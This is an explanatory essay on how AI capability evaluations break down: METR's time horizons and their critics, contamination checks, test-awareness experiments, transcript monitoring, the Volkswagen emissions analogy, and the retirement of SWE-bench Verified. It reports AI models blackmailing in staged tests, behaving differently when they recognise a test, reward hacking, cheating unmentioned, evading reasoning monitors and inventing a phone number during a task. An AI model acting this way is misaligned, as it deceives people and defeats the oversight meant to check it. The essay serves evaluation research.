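The models were the same, so none of these changes reflects progress in AI. METR attributes them mainly to the new tasks and to chance. METR had also switched to a different testing framework, Inspect, but tests of several models in both frameworks suggested that the switch mattered much less. Because the older models' horizons fell and the newer ones' rose, the estimated doubling time for growth since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131.

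Version 1.1 increased the number of tasks of at least eight hours from 14 to 31. This narrowed the intervals, and the upper limit for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times its estimate. But people had completed only 5 of the 31 tasks under timed conditions, compared with 6 of the 14 in the first suite. METR extended the range mostly with tasks whose lengths were estimated, and Barry found such estimates to be less accurate than timings.

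The extra range didn't last long. In March 2026, Cotra, who works at METR, wrote that the suite was nearly saturated and that it was very hard to tell different levels of ability apart. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned on the chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. According to Nguyen and Fithian, that model was the last on the version 1.1 chart.

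Longer tasks are expensive to make. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* gives the example of asking two specialists to complete each of 50 new 32-hour tasks. That would take at least 3,200 hours of work and could easily cost more than a million dollars, not including the cost of designing the tasks.

In November 2026, METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) that public models reach horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. It estimates that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people it tested.

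In January, Cotra predicted a leading horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, after the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6, she thought her software forecasts were much too conservative. The November figure of 27 hours is close to her original prediction, though it comes from different tasks and the year isn't over.

METR also added work that a program can't easily score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results suggest that a 27-hour horizon on checkable tasks doesn't carry over to work that depends on judgement. However, Kinniment and colleagues find that models are also improving on hard-to-score tasks.

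### What critics say about the chart

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that the chart's flaws are too serious to repair. One complaint is that the tasks are unrealistic because a program can score them, they don't involve working with anyone else, and single mistakes rarely matter much. METR's original paper rated its tasks for "messiness", meaning features that make real work harder, and no model at the time passed more than 30% of the messier half. Witkin thinks that should have been the main result. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam makes a similar argument from AI companies' data on their own work.

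METR agrees with much of this. It says that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work and that a long horizon doesn't mean AI can automate a job. Kwa adds that horizons differ between fields, and were 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight than for software. A horizon from METR's suite is therefore a poor guide to how much of an office worker's day a model could take over.

Witkin's other main complaint is about the human timings. The original benchmark had only about three successful timings per task in its main set, from people recruited largely through METR employees' professional networks. METR paid them by the hour, which gave some a reason to work slowly, although it also offered bonuses for success and for being the fastest. They were also new to the material. METR found that its own engineers solved problems from its own code 5 to 18 times faster than they did.

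METR says a two-hour task should mean two hours for a new employee or contractor, not for someone who already knows the project. This is reasonable, but it changes how people should read the chart. If experienced insiders were also 5 to 18 times faster on longer tasks, a 12-hour task would take them between 40 minutes and 2.4 hours.

Other choices make the tasks look too short. METR leaves out failed attempts because people often gave up for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty. But if someone gives up after six hours, that is still some evidence that the task takes longer than that. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that accounting for failed attempts raises the horizons by 28–47%.

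Witkin also suspects that contamination inflates the results, because roughly a third of the task families he could identify in the original benchmark's main set had public solutions. Barry's comparison of private and public tasks weakens this objection for most models, but it can't rule out training on similar tasks.

Shashwat Goel's *How to game the METR plot* (2025) points out that most of the progress at the frontier in 2025 took place between horizons of one and four hours, where the original suite had only 14 tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed about 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours, but its 50% horizon was only 59 minutes because it failed every task lasting two to four hours, of which Goel counted just six. Because METR had published descriptions of the tasks, a company could also raise its models' horizons by training them on similar tasks, even unintentionally.

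Goel also suspects that the steady trend is almost built into the method. A version of the trend appears even if one uses only each model's overall pass rate, regardless of which tasks it passed. A METR employee, speaking personally, replied that many different curves give the same exponential trend. Goel is right that the horizon mostly converts a pass rate into hours. But the conversion doesn't determine when better models appear, so a slowdown in AI progress would still show up on the chart.

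Kwa concedes that the number of tasks had become a problem by the end of 2025. Making tasks and timing people were expensive, so METR had done only enough work for a reliable trend. The trend was always its main result, and Kwa thinks many readers take the individual horizons too literally.

### Why the doubling time is steadier than the horizons

If every task length were overestimated by a factor of two, every horizon would be too, but the time it takes for horizons to double would stay the same. The trend can therefore be right even when errors make the individual figures unreliable.

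ErnestScribbler tested this in November 2026 by including the uncertainty in the human timings. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a consistent error as large as the typical difference between two people would change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Witkin had expected the uncertainty in the timings to be enormous. He seems to be wrong about random errors, which widened the horizons' intervals by only 14%, but a consistent error could be as serious for the horizons as he feared.

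Witkin argues that the doubling time is unreliable too, because the errors may be larger for long tasks. An expert can't be much faster than a novice at a one-minute task, but could be many times faster at a 16-hour one. If the one-minute tasks are timed correctly but the 16-hour tasks really take four hours, going from the short tasks to the long ones would take 7.9 doublings instead of 9.9. The true doubling time would then be about 25% longer, for example five months instead of four.

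That is a modest change for a fourfold error, because the error is spread over a wide range. But if the whole error arose between one hour and 16 hours, the four apparent doublings would be only two real ones, and the doubling time over that stretch would be twice as long as it seemed. Kwa thinks the range of task lengths, which covers a factor of about 10,000, protects the long-run trend. He also warns, crediting his colleague Tom Cunningham, that METR could be misjudging the acceleration in 2025, because most of the longer tasks have no human timings.

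The error could also go the other way. If METR's strongest engineers attempted the hardest tasks, those tasks would look shorter than they are for a typical engineer, and real growth would be faster than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this without more data and has asked METR for it.

Changing the tasks affects the trend more than changing the timings. Version 1.1, which changed the tasks, shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 by about 20%. The largest change in ErnestScribbler's analysis, which kept the tasks fixed, was half that. METR's figure of 3.6 months comes from another new set of tasks, so that change may again explain part of the difference from earlier figures.

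Doublings of the time horizon may also represent different amounts of progress. Nguyen and Fithian allowed the relationship between how long a task takes humans and how hard it is for AI to be a curve rather than a straight line. They found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI systems. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their model predicted results on unseen tasks better than a straight line did. They don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, but they see no reason why tasks longer than a day should follow the same pattern as shorter ones.

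### Which claims hold up at the edge

A saturated suite most safely supports a lower bound on what a model can do. Even the lowest estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 in the table above is over five hours, several times the best horizon of a year earlier. METR's review of suspicious runs is important because counting invalid passes could inflate that lower bound.

Rapid growth over several years is also well supported. METR's best horizon rose from about one hour in March 2025 to 27 hours in November 2026, which is roughly 4.8 doublings in 20 months, or one every 4.2 months. Even if the latest figure were double the true value, the horizon would still have doubled every 5.3 months. The evidence that growth has sped up within the past few months is much weaker, because it depends on the models nearest the top of the measurable range and on which tasks METR used.

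Precise horizons and close rankings are unreliable. Comparisons between models are somewhat more reliable than the separate intervals suggest, because the models attempt the same tasks, but Kwa sees little point in asking whether a new model is 10% or 20% ahead of the last one. Horizons at high reliability are also impractical to measure. He estimates that a 99% horizon would require about 300 very different tasks in each range of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty.

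Forecasts are even less reliable. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Jonas Moss, 2026) fitted four reasonable models to the version 1.1 data. The models matched past results equally well but gave very different forecasts. It is also unclear what a horizon of several months would mean, because people rarely work that long without talking to colleagues, and METR's tasks don't include any collaboration.

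A saturated suite is least useful for showing that a model can't do something, which is often what a safety decision requires. Suppose a company had promised extra precautions for any model with a time horizon above 40 hours. METR's best estimate for Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, but the interval around that estimate extended to 66 hours. To show that the model's horizon was below 40 hours, METR would have needed longer tasks that the model reliably failed.

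## How can evaluators notice that an assumption no longer holds?

Saturation shows up in the pass rate, but most other broken assumptions leave it looking normal, so evaluators have to look for them while the harness is in use. Checking when the harness is built isn't enough, because the models that break an assumption may not exist yet.

### Changing one thing and running the test again

The easiest check is to monitor how each run ended. If a new model runs out of tokens in 30% of its failed runs, compared with 2% for the previous model, the token budget has probably become too small. The evaluator can then double the budget on a sample of tasks and keep doubling it until scores stop rising.

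Noise can make it hard to tell whether gains have stopped. Suppose that after a doubling, 14 of 200 tasks change from fail to pass and 4 change from pass to fail, a gain of 5 percentage points. Only the 18 tasks that changed add noise to this comparison, so the standard error is about 2.1 points and the gain is probably real. With 50 tasks and changes in the same proportions, the standard error would be about 4.2 points, and the evaluator couldn't tell whether the gain was real.

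Even a flat curve shows only that more budget wouldn't help in this harness. If the scaffold deletes a model's plans, as happened to GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3, the model might level off at a low score however long it runs.

Evaluators who convert scores into another quantity, such as a time horizon, can refit the same results with other reasonable statistical models. They should choose these alternatives in advance, drop any that predict held-out tasks badly, and report the spread of the remaining estimates. METR's refits lowered Claude Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to as little as 5.3, but some of the same choices made little difference for weaker AI models. A spread that widens with each release is a sign that AI models are moving beyond the range the tasks cover. Refitting can't reveal a faulty scorer, because every fit uses the same passes and failures.

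When the harness and the models change together, evaluators have to rerun older models to separate the two effects. If an old model scores 40% in the old harness and 48% in the new one, and a new model scores 60% in the new harness, the harness accounts for 8 points of the 20-point rise. This calculation assumes that the new harness changes both models' scores equally, but it often doesn't. For example, METR's revised suite shortened GPT-4's time horizon by 57% and lengthened GPT-5's by 55%. Evaluators can test the assumption by also running the new model in the old harness.

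METR (2026) revised 53 tasks. For 13 of them, it changed only the estimate of how long a human takes, so it could reuse the old passes and failures. For the other 40, an evaluator has to run the old models again, which requires access to models that companies eventually withdraw.

Evaluators can also rerun one old model regularly without deliberately changing anything. If its score drops, the cause is probably a change in the test environment, such as the website redesigns that broke 13 of OSWorld's browser tasks. A steady score doesn't guarantee that newer models' scores are valid, because the old model may never use a loophole or reach a limit that distorts theirs.

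### Tasks that stop fitting

On a sound benchmark, a stronger model should be more likely than a weaker one to pass any given task. Exam designers often express this with a formula much like METR's, in which a system of ability $a$ passes a task of difficulty $d$ with probability

$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(a-d)}}$$

If a task's difficulty is 3 units above a model's ability, the chance of a pass is 4.7%, and a pass would be about 4.5 standard deviations above the expected result. A few such unexpected results will happen by luck among hundreds of tasks, so evaluators look for tasks that produce them across many models. The cause could be a wrong answer key, as with Jiang and colleagues' correlation check, or a scorer that rejects the more thorough answers of stronger models.

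Truong and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, tested statistics of this kind on nine widely used benchmarks. They flagged the questions with the most unusual patterns, and expert reviewers confirmed a problem in up to 84% of them. That figure doesn't measure how many faulty questions had normal patterns and escaped review.

For a harness already in use, the evaluator would recalculate these statistics for each new generation of models. A task that no longer fits is worth checking even if its overall pass rate is unremarkable. Some will be false alarms, probably including the research-engineering problem that Claude Opus 4.6 solved and Opus 4.5 didn't. The formula assumes that a single ability explains all the results, so a model with an unusual mix of skills will also trigger alarms.

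These statistics also need results from many models, and they miss any fault that affects every task in the same way. For example, if agents gained internet access and every task became easier, the tasks' order of difficulty might hardly change.

### Looking for remembered answers

Evaluators can check for contamination by giving a model part of a task and asking for details it could know only from having seen the rest. When OpenAI tried this on SWE-bench Verified, leading models could reproduce the original human-written fix for some tasks, which is strong evidence that those tasks were contaminated. Failure to reproduce a fix is much weaker evidence that a task is uncontaminated, because a model can benefit from having seen a solution without being able to repeat it word for word.

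*Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren et al., 2023) uses the order of a benchmark's questions to detect whether a model has trained on them. A model that has never seen the benchmark should not consistently assign the published order a higher probability than shuffled ones, so a model that does has probably trained on the published file. The method worked for a model with only 1.4 billion parameters and a test set of 1,000 examples. But it requires the model's probabilities, which many companies don't release, and it would miss a model that had trained on the questions in some other order.

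Evaluators can measure the effect of contamination more directly by writing new questions of the same kind and difficulty. Scale AI did this in 2024 for GSM8K, a popular set of school arithmetic problems. Some models scored up to 8% lower on the new questions, though the leading models of the time showed little sign of a drop. Even new questions would not reveal whether a model had been trained specifically to do well on that kind of question.

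### Testing with and without signs of a test

Evaluators can test whether a model behaves differently when it recognises a test by writing two versions of each situation that differ only in how much they look like a test. One might have a company called "Example Corp" and a conveniently placed file of secrets, while the other might have ordinary names and a cluttered folder. Evaluators randomly assign runs to the two versions and compare how often the model misbehaves.

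The random assignment is important. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether a staged situation was real. The model blackmailed a fictional executive in 55.1% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it concluded that it was a test. That belief probably explains much of the difference. But the model's own conclusion determined which group each run fell into, so the groups could also have differed in something else, such as how carefully the model had reasoned.

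Differences in rare behaviour take many runs to detect. If a model misbehaves in 1% of runs without clues and 0.5% with them, an evaluator needs about 4,700 runs of each version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

Finding no difference is also hard to interpret, because the model may have recognised both versions as tests. Models were already fairly good at this in 2025. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, by Needham and colleagues, found that Gemini 2.5 Pro could tell test transcripts from real ones with an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. More recently, Zvi Mowshowitz concluded in *Gemini 4 Argon*, based on Google's safety report, that this newer model recognises tests much more often than earlier Gemini models, but that the evidence on whether this affects its results is mixed. Apollo's sandbagging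 test of GPT-5.5 left a similar doubt. One remedy is to build the clue-free version from records of real use, with private details removed, although the model may still notice that its actions have no real effects.

### Reading the transcripts

Reading what a model did is the most direct way to find out whether it earned its score. To look for illegitimate successes, an evaluator draws runs at random from those that the scorer passed. If a share $r$ of them are illegitimate, the chance of drawing at least one in $n$ is

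$$1-(1-r)^n$$

With $r = 0.05$ and $n = 59$, this is $1 - 0.95^{59}$, or just over 95%. The calculation assumes that the reader recognises an illegitimate success on seeing one. A reader who recognises only half of them in effect faces a rate of 2.5%, and the chance of noticing one in 59 falls to about 78%. These are the sample sizes needed for a 95% chance:

| Share of successes that are illegitimate | Reader recognises all | Reader recognises half |
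|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 59 |
| 5% | 59 | 119 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 |
| 0.3% | 998 | 1,996 |

A sample of 59 is enough to notice a common problem but too small to measure its rate precisely. If the reader finds three illegitimate successes in the sample, the best estimate of the rate is 5%, with a 95% interval from about 1% to 14%. If the score depends mostly on a few long tasks, as METR's time horizons do for the best models, the evaluator should read every success on those tasks and a sample of the successes on the others.

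People can't read every run in full, because a single long one can produce hundreds of millions of tokens, according to Kapoor and colleagues. Evaluators such as CAISI therefore have an AI model search the runs first, although Kapoor and colleagues warn that even an automated search may not find every important behaviour. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says that METR detected many cases of cheating when it searched GPT-5's private reasoning this way. The search also helped METR conclude that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose.

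To find out what the AI reader misses, people also have to read a random sample of the runs it did not flag. Say it flags 20 of 1,000 successes and people confirm 15. If they then read 100 of the other 980 and find one more case, there are probably about 10 among all 980. The AI reader would have caught roughly 15 out of 25, or 60%. This estimate is very uncertain because it depends on one missed case.

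How well this works depends on what models write down. METR gave models questions they couldn't answer without a planted clue. When a model had to reason step by step to use the clue, its written reasoning almost always contained enough for an automated monitor to notice that it had done so. Simple shortcuts need less reasoning and are easier to miss, and AISI found that models often cheated without mentioning it. Newer models may also be better at hiding what they do. According to Mowshowitz, Gemini 4 Argon can often evade monitoring of its reasoning when it has a motive to, though doing so makes it worse at hard tasks.

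### When the laboratory and the road disagree

Each of these methods tests for a particular fault, but comparing test results with results in the field can reveal faults nobody thought to look for, because any broken assumption that matters in use should eventually widen the gap between the two. Europe's car emissions tests are probably the best example.

For decades, European regulators measured a new car's fuel use and carbon dioxide emissions in a laboratory, on a gentle driving cycle that lasted about 20 minutes. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, compared the official figures with fuel records from drivers and company fleets. Cars emitted about 9% more carbon dioxide on the road than in the laboratory in 2001, and about 42% more by 2015.

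The change in the gap between official and on-road emissions was more informative than its size. A steady gap of 9% would have made every car look slightly too clean without affecting the trend, but the gap grew from 9% in 2001 to 42% in 2015. Over that period, the official average for new cars fell 29%, from about 170 grams per kilometre to about 120. Adjusting both figures for the gap gives about 185 and 170, a drop of only 8%, so most of the official improvement did not happen on the road. The ICCT mainly blamed carmakers' growing use of loopholes in the test procedure, such as starting with a fully charged battery so that the engine had less work to do.

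Volkswagen's fraud involved a different pollutant, nitrogen oxides from diesel engines. In 2013, researchers at West Virginia University, working for the ICCT, fitted portable measuring equipment to three diesel cars and drove them on American roads. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit and another 5 to 20 times, though both had passed in the laboratory. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit, so ordinary driving alone couldn't explain the Volkswagens' high emissions.

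In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that Volkswagen's software recognised the laboratory test from signs such as steering wheel position, speed and how long the engine had been running. The software turned on the full emissions controls only during a test. Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software. Repeating the same kind of test in more laboratories would not have exposed it.

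More than a year passed between the university's results and this announcement, and during that time Volkswagen blamed technical faults and unusual driving conditions. A gap between test and field results shows that something is wrong, but evaluators need other methods to find the cause.

From September 2017, new car models in the European Union also had to pass a test on real roads. In this test, diesel cars could at first emit up to 168 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre, 2.1 times the laboratory limit of 80 milligrams. In 2020, regulators lowered this to 1.43 times the laboratory limit, or about 114 milligrams, for new models.

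Regulators also introduced a more realistic laboratory cycle in 2017, but its results soon became less accurate too. Using German data, the ICCT found that the gap between official and real-world carbon dioxide emissions grew from about 8% for cars registered in 2018 to 14% for those registered in 2022. The gap was much larger for plug-in hybrids, whose official figures assume that people drive mostly on electric power. Many owners rarely plug them in, and the European Commission found that plug-in hybrids registered in 2021 emitted on average about 3.5 times their official figure. Regulators could measure this because new cars now record their fuel use on the road.

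### What AI companies record about their own use

AI companies have begun to publish something similar. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) used an AI classifier to judge whether coding agents had succeeded at tasks its researchers gave them, and grouped the tasks by how long a person would need. The follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), reports that between March and October, the rate of success without human help rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

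Success rates vary a lot by type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of requests to monitor a training run but only 25% of requests to write code for serving models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports rates of 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

These rates are much lower than benchmarks would suggest. Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, estimates that agents succeed at 80% of real research tasks only when the tasks are no longer than about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The lengths predicted from METR's tasks and the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, are 41 times too long for Google and 33 times too long for OpenAI.

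The size of this gap is hard to interpret, partly because OpenAI and METR may count human time differently. OpenAI's task lengths may be based on how fast insiders work, and insiders were 5 to 18 times faster than newcomers in METR's comparison. A 27-hour METR task could then correspond to an OpenAI task of 1.5 to 5.4 hours. Fitting METR's kind of curve to OpenAI's two October figures gives a 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours, which is within that range. The difference in human time could therefore explain the whole gap at 50% success, but not a gap of 33 or 41 times at 80%.

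Faults unrelated to an agent's ability have a large effect on its 80% horizon. Researchers sometimes give agents vague or impossible requests, and the agents' tools sometimes break. With a curve as shallow as OpenAI's in October, making 10% of requests impossible would cut the 80% horizon to about a third of its original length. Naam adjusts OpenAI's figure for such faults, but the right adjustment is uncertain.

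As with the cars, the change over time is probably more useful than the size of the gap. The same curve, fitted separately to the figures for March and October, gives these rough horizons:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% success | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 2.6 times |
| 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3 times |

For comparison, the Russian technology site iXBT reports in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) that OpenAI's internal version of the Epoch index has been rising by 16.4 points a year. By Naam's rule of thumb, five points double the 80% horizon, so this rise implies that the horizon grew by a factor of about 3.8 over those seven months. On these figures, the gap at 80% success roughly tripled, which supports Naam's claim that it is widening.

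That conclusion needs some caution, because each curve rests on only two points, both for tasks far longer than 16 minutes. Researchers may also have changed what they delegate. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that this could explain part of the improvement. Such a change could also hide some improvement, if researchers give better agents harder and vaguer work. OpenAI's September analysis also left out every task whose outcome the classifier couldn't determine, and those may be the messiest ones. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in that analysis still needed a person to step in at least once.

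Google's data can't show whether the gap is growing, because the chart Naam uses covers only one period. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report, finds no significant acceleration of AI research as a whole, although AI is automating some parts of the work.

The company data are good evidence that a benchmark horizon overstates the length of tasks that researchers can hand over and expect to get back finished, but weaker evidence that the benchmarks are getting worse at tracking progress. To test the second claim, a company could keep a fixed sample of real requests, with the files as they were at the time, and give it to each new model. People outside the team could then judge the results without knowing which model produced them.

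### When every test shares the assumption

A change is hardest to notice when every test misses it for the same reason. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's tasks, like those in most benchmarks, are well defined, self-contained and easy to verify.

If a new training method made models better only at tasks like those in the benchmarks, scores on all the benchmarks would rise together and rank the models similarly. No task would look out of place, older models would keep their old scores, and the successes in the transcripts would all be legitimate. The scores would still accurately measure performance on the benchmark tasks, but they would be increasingly misleading about how well models do other work.

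Adding more benchmarks would help very little. If each of $n$ benchmarks has a typical error of $s$, and every pair of errors has a correlation of $\rho$, the typical error of their average is

$$s\sqrt{\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}}$$

If each benchmark score has a standard error of 5 points, averaging 20 benchmarks with independent errors would reduce the standard error to 1.1 points. If the errors had a pairwise correlation of 0.5, the average would have a standard error of 3.6 points, and no number of benchmarks would bring it below 3.5.

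METR's recent investigation of Anthropic has this weakness. METR had access that outsiders lack, though Anthropic redacted some of the findings. It estimated that the capabilities of Anthropic's models are advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, with an interval from 1.3 to 3 times. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, treats this as strong evidence that AI is speeding up its own development. But the estimate comes from a capability index of the same kind as Epoch's. If benchmarks have become less representative of real research, the index probably has too, so the estimate can't be used to answer Naam's objection.

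If several evaluations share a false assumption, only a method that doesn't rely on it can reveal the error. In a 2025 trial, for example, METR randomly assigned whether experienced open-source developers could use AI tools on each task in their own projects, then measured how long the work took. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, even though the developers believed it was speeding them up. The models are long out of date, but the method doesn't depend on a benchmark's scorer or on tasks written for a test.

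The trial also gives evaluators reason to be cautious about surveys. According to Infobae, 27 of 28 OpenAI researchers said they would rather work with the latest internal model than with a mid-career engineer plus a model from 2024. These researchers could be sincere and still be wrong, as METR's developers were about their own speed.

Some useful evidence is a by-product of ordinary work. OpenAI noticed fewer posts in one of its main internal channels for technical help, and one team stopped holding help sessions for researchers. The company found no sign that the questions had moved to another channel run by people. These changes suggest that agents are solving problems that used to require a colleague, and they are stronger evidence of this than a benchmark of coding tasks could provide.

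A few long trials in the real world can also reveal behaviour that no benchmark was designed to measure. When Kapoor and colleagues had an agent publish an iPhone app, it invented a phone number for Apple's reviewers. A scorer that checked only whether the app reached the store would have counted the run as a success. The run cost $1,000 in total, but writing the app, the only part a standard coding benchmark would have measured, cost just $25. The agent spent nearly all the rest checking whether Apple had approved the app.

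Independent evidence can also be wrong, and it usually arrives later than a benchmark score. By the time a field trial ends, developers may have replaced the models in it. Evaluators can still compare the results with the benchmark predictions for those models. Repeating this for each generation would give them a record like the ICCT's for cars, which showed a widening gap years before the public learned about Volkswagen's software.

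## What should follow when an assumption fails, and what do AI rules require?

An evaluator who finds a false assumption can narrow the claim, correct the score, repair the harness and rerun earlier systems on it, or retire the test. The best choice depends mostly on how much the evaluator knows about the error.

### Narrowing the claim or correcting the score

Narrowing the claim takes the least work, and it works when the evaluator knows the direction of an error but not its size. For instance, a score that is still rising at the largest budget can be reported as a lower bound. When an attacker could keep trying, OpenAI also suggests reporting the expected cost per success. If an attempt costs $c$ and succeeds with probability $p$, the expected cost is $c/p$. An agent that breaks into a network on 5% of attempts, at $50 each, would cost an attacker about $1,000 per break-in, so an agent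 with a low score can still be a serious threat.

Correcting a score requires knowing which results are wrong. METR could correct GPT-5.4's time horizon because its reviewers had found the individual runs that involved reward hacking. Evaluators who knew only that roughly a tenth of all successes are false could not rank two models with similar scores, since one may cheat more than the other.

Evaluators who have kept every model's result on every task can also delete faulty tasks and recalculate old scores without rerunning anything. But the new scores depend on which tasks they inspect. Suppose a model passes 80 of 100 tasks, and the evaluators check only the 20 failures and delete 10 as broken. The score rises to 80 out of 90, or 89%. If they had also checked the passes, found 10 wrong answers that the tests had accepted, and counted those as failures, the score would be 70 out of 90,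 or 78%.

### Repair makes old scores hard to compare

Repairing a harness makes future scores more accurate, but old and new scores then come from different tests. Kapoor and colleagues argue that this conflict is inherent in benchmarks. People use them to compare models over time, yet many faults are discovered only when a more capable model finds a shortcut that the designers hadn't anticipated. Fixing the fault means updating the benchmark, which can take months, and rerunning the older models.

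METR did this for 14 models when it revised its suite. Where companies have withdrawn the old models, evaluators can run a few remaining models on both versions and use the difference to convert the old scores. But each conversion adds error. If each has an independent error of 3 points, a comparison across four conversions has an error of $3\sqrt{4}$, or 6 points, which is larger than many gaps between leading models.

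Scores from an unrepaired harness only look comparable, because newer models may exploit a fault that older ones never found. A better compromise is to number each version, run the old and new versions in parallel for a while, and never plot scores from different versions as a single trend. The NRC similarly makes companies test a frozen version of a reactor code, then reviews larger changes to it in more depth.

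### Retiring SWE-bench Verified

Some faults are too widespread to repair. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, after the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the remaining failures were caused by the models or the tasks, OpenAI had at least six software engineers review each of the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. The engineers found serious faults in 82 of the tasks (59.4%).

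In 49 of these, the tests required details that a correct repair didn't need. One task is to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints, but its tests import a function, `get_annotation`, that isn't in the task description, so a correct repair that uses any other name fails. In another 26, the tests checked for features that weren't in the task description, and the last seven had various other faults.

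The 82 tasks make up 16.4% of the benchmark. If no model could pass any of them honestly, the highest honest score would be 83.6%, less than three points above the record. But GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, the hidden tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, and the model's reasoning shows that it remembered roughly which release had introduced it. Those 31 tasks could be worth up to 6.2 points, about as much as the six-month improvement.

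OpenAI could not have removed the contamination by deleting the 82 faulty tasks. Each model may have seen different answers in training, so no single correction would be fair to all of them. OpenAI was therefore right to retire the benchmark for comparing the strongest models. It still has uses, though. Kapoor and colleagues point out that even a saturated benchmark can measure how cheaply and reliably models do the work.

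The replacement OpenAI had recommended, SWE-bench Pro, soon failed too. The best score on it rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a later audit of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 for closer inspection. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 tasks to be broken, while human engineers, five per task, judged 249 to be broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and has withdrawn its recommendation.

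If only 70% of the tasks are sound, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed at least about a third of the broken ones. Some broken tasks have tests so weak that an incomplete solution passes, and copying may explain passes on others. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' version histories. The share of broken tasks could be higher than 30%, because the detailed reviews covered only the tasks the filter had flagged.

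Replacing a test of long tasks is expensive. Timing people on 50 new tasks alone could cost more than a million dollars, and models might saturate the tasks before the test was ready. Without a harder test, companies fall back on judgement. Anthropic had used tests to rule out a higher risk level, but Claude Opus 4.6 did so well on them that the company relied instead on a survey of 16 of its researchers, who said the model could not fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher there. These researchers know the work well, but outsiders have good reason to want more evidence than a company's survey of its own staff.

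### What open-world evaluations offer

Kapoor and colleagues' open-world evaluations avoid much of the conflict between repair and comparison. In each, an agent attempts one or a few long tasks, usually in a real setting. People study the records closely instead of relying on a single score, and they may help the agent past irrelevant obstacles.

Before the iPhone app trial, the evaluators did two practice runs and fixed the faults they found, and no earlier scores depended on the old setup. During the trial, people intervened five times. Four interventions were due to Apple's rules, the evaluators' approval step or a crash in the agent's software, and only one was due to the agent, which had lost track of its login details. A benchmark might have counted any of the five as a failure.

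The evaluators also told the agent that it was being tested. That could have spoiled a test of honesty, but this was a test of ability, and an agent that publishes a working app has shown it can do so even if it was told about the test. Telling the agent also let the evaluators explain which obstacles it could hand over to a person. But they suspect that judging it on how rarely it needed help may have encouraged it to invent the phone number it gave Apple.

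These trials have major drawbacks. They are hard to repeat exactly, they need expert reviewers, and they can't rank models reliably because two runs of the same agent may differ more than two agents do. Comparing results over time is also difficult because the internet changes and later agents may find accounts of earlier trials. Success can also be hard to define. For example, Apple approved the app even though its sound switch did nothing and its advertising screenshots had visible formatting errors.

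One run also leaves the success rate almost unknown. If an agent succeeds, its true success rate is probably above 5%, because success would be unlikely at a lower rate. If it fails, the same reasoning rules out only rates above 95%. Open-world evaluations are therefore useful for early warning that an agent can do something, but they are weak evidence that it can't.

### A proposal to make developers justify their assumptions

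All of these responses begin after someone has noticed a fault. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, want developers to state and defend their assumptions before anyone relies on the tests. Both worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Developers treat a model as safe to release if evaluators can't get it to do certain test tasks.
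2. That inference is sound only if several assumptions about the tests are true.
3. Without good reasons to believe those assumptions, nobody should draw conclusions about the model's abilities beyond the tests themselves.
4. Developers of high-risk systems should not continue unless the assumptions very probably hold.

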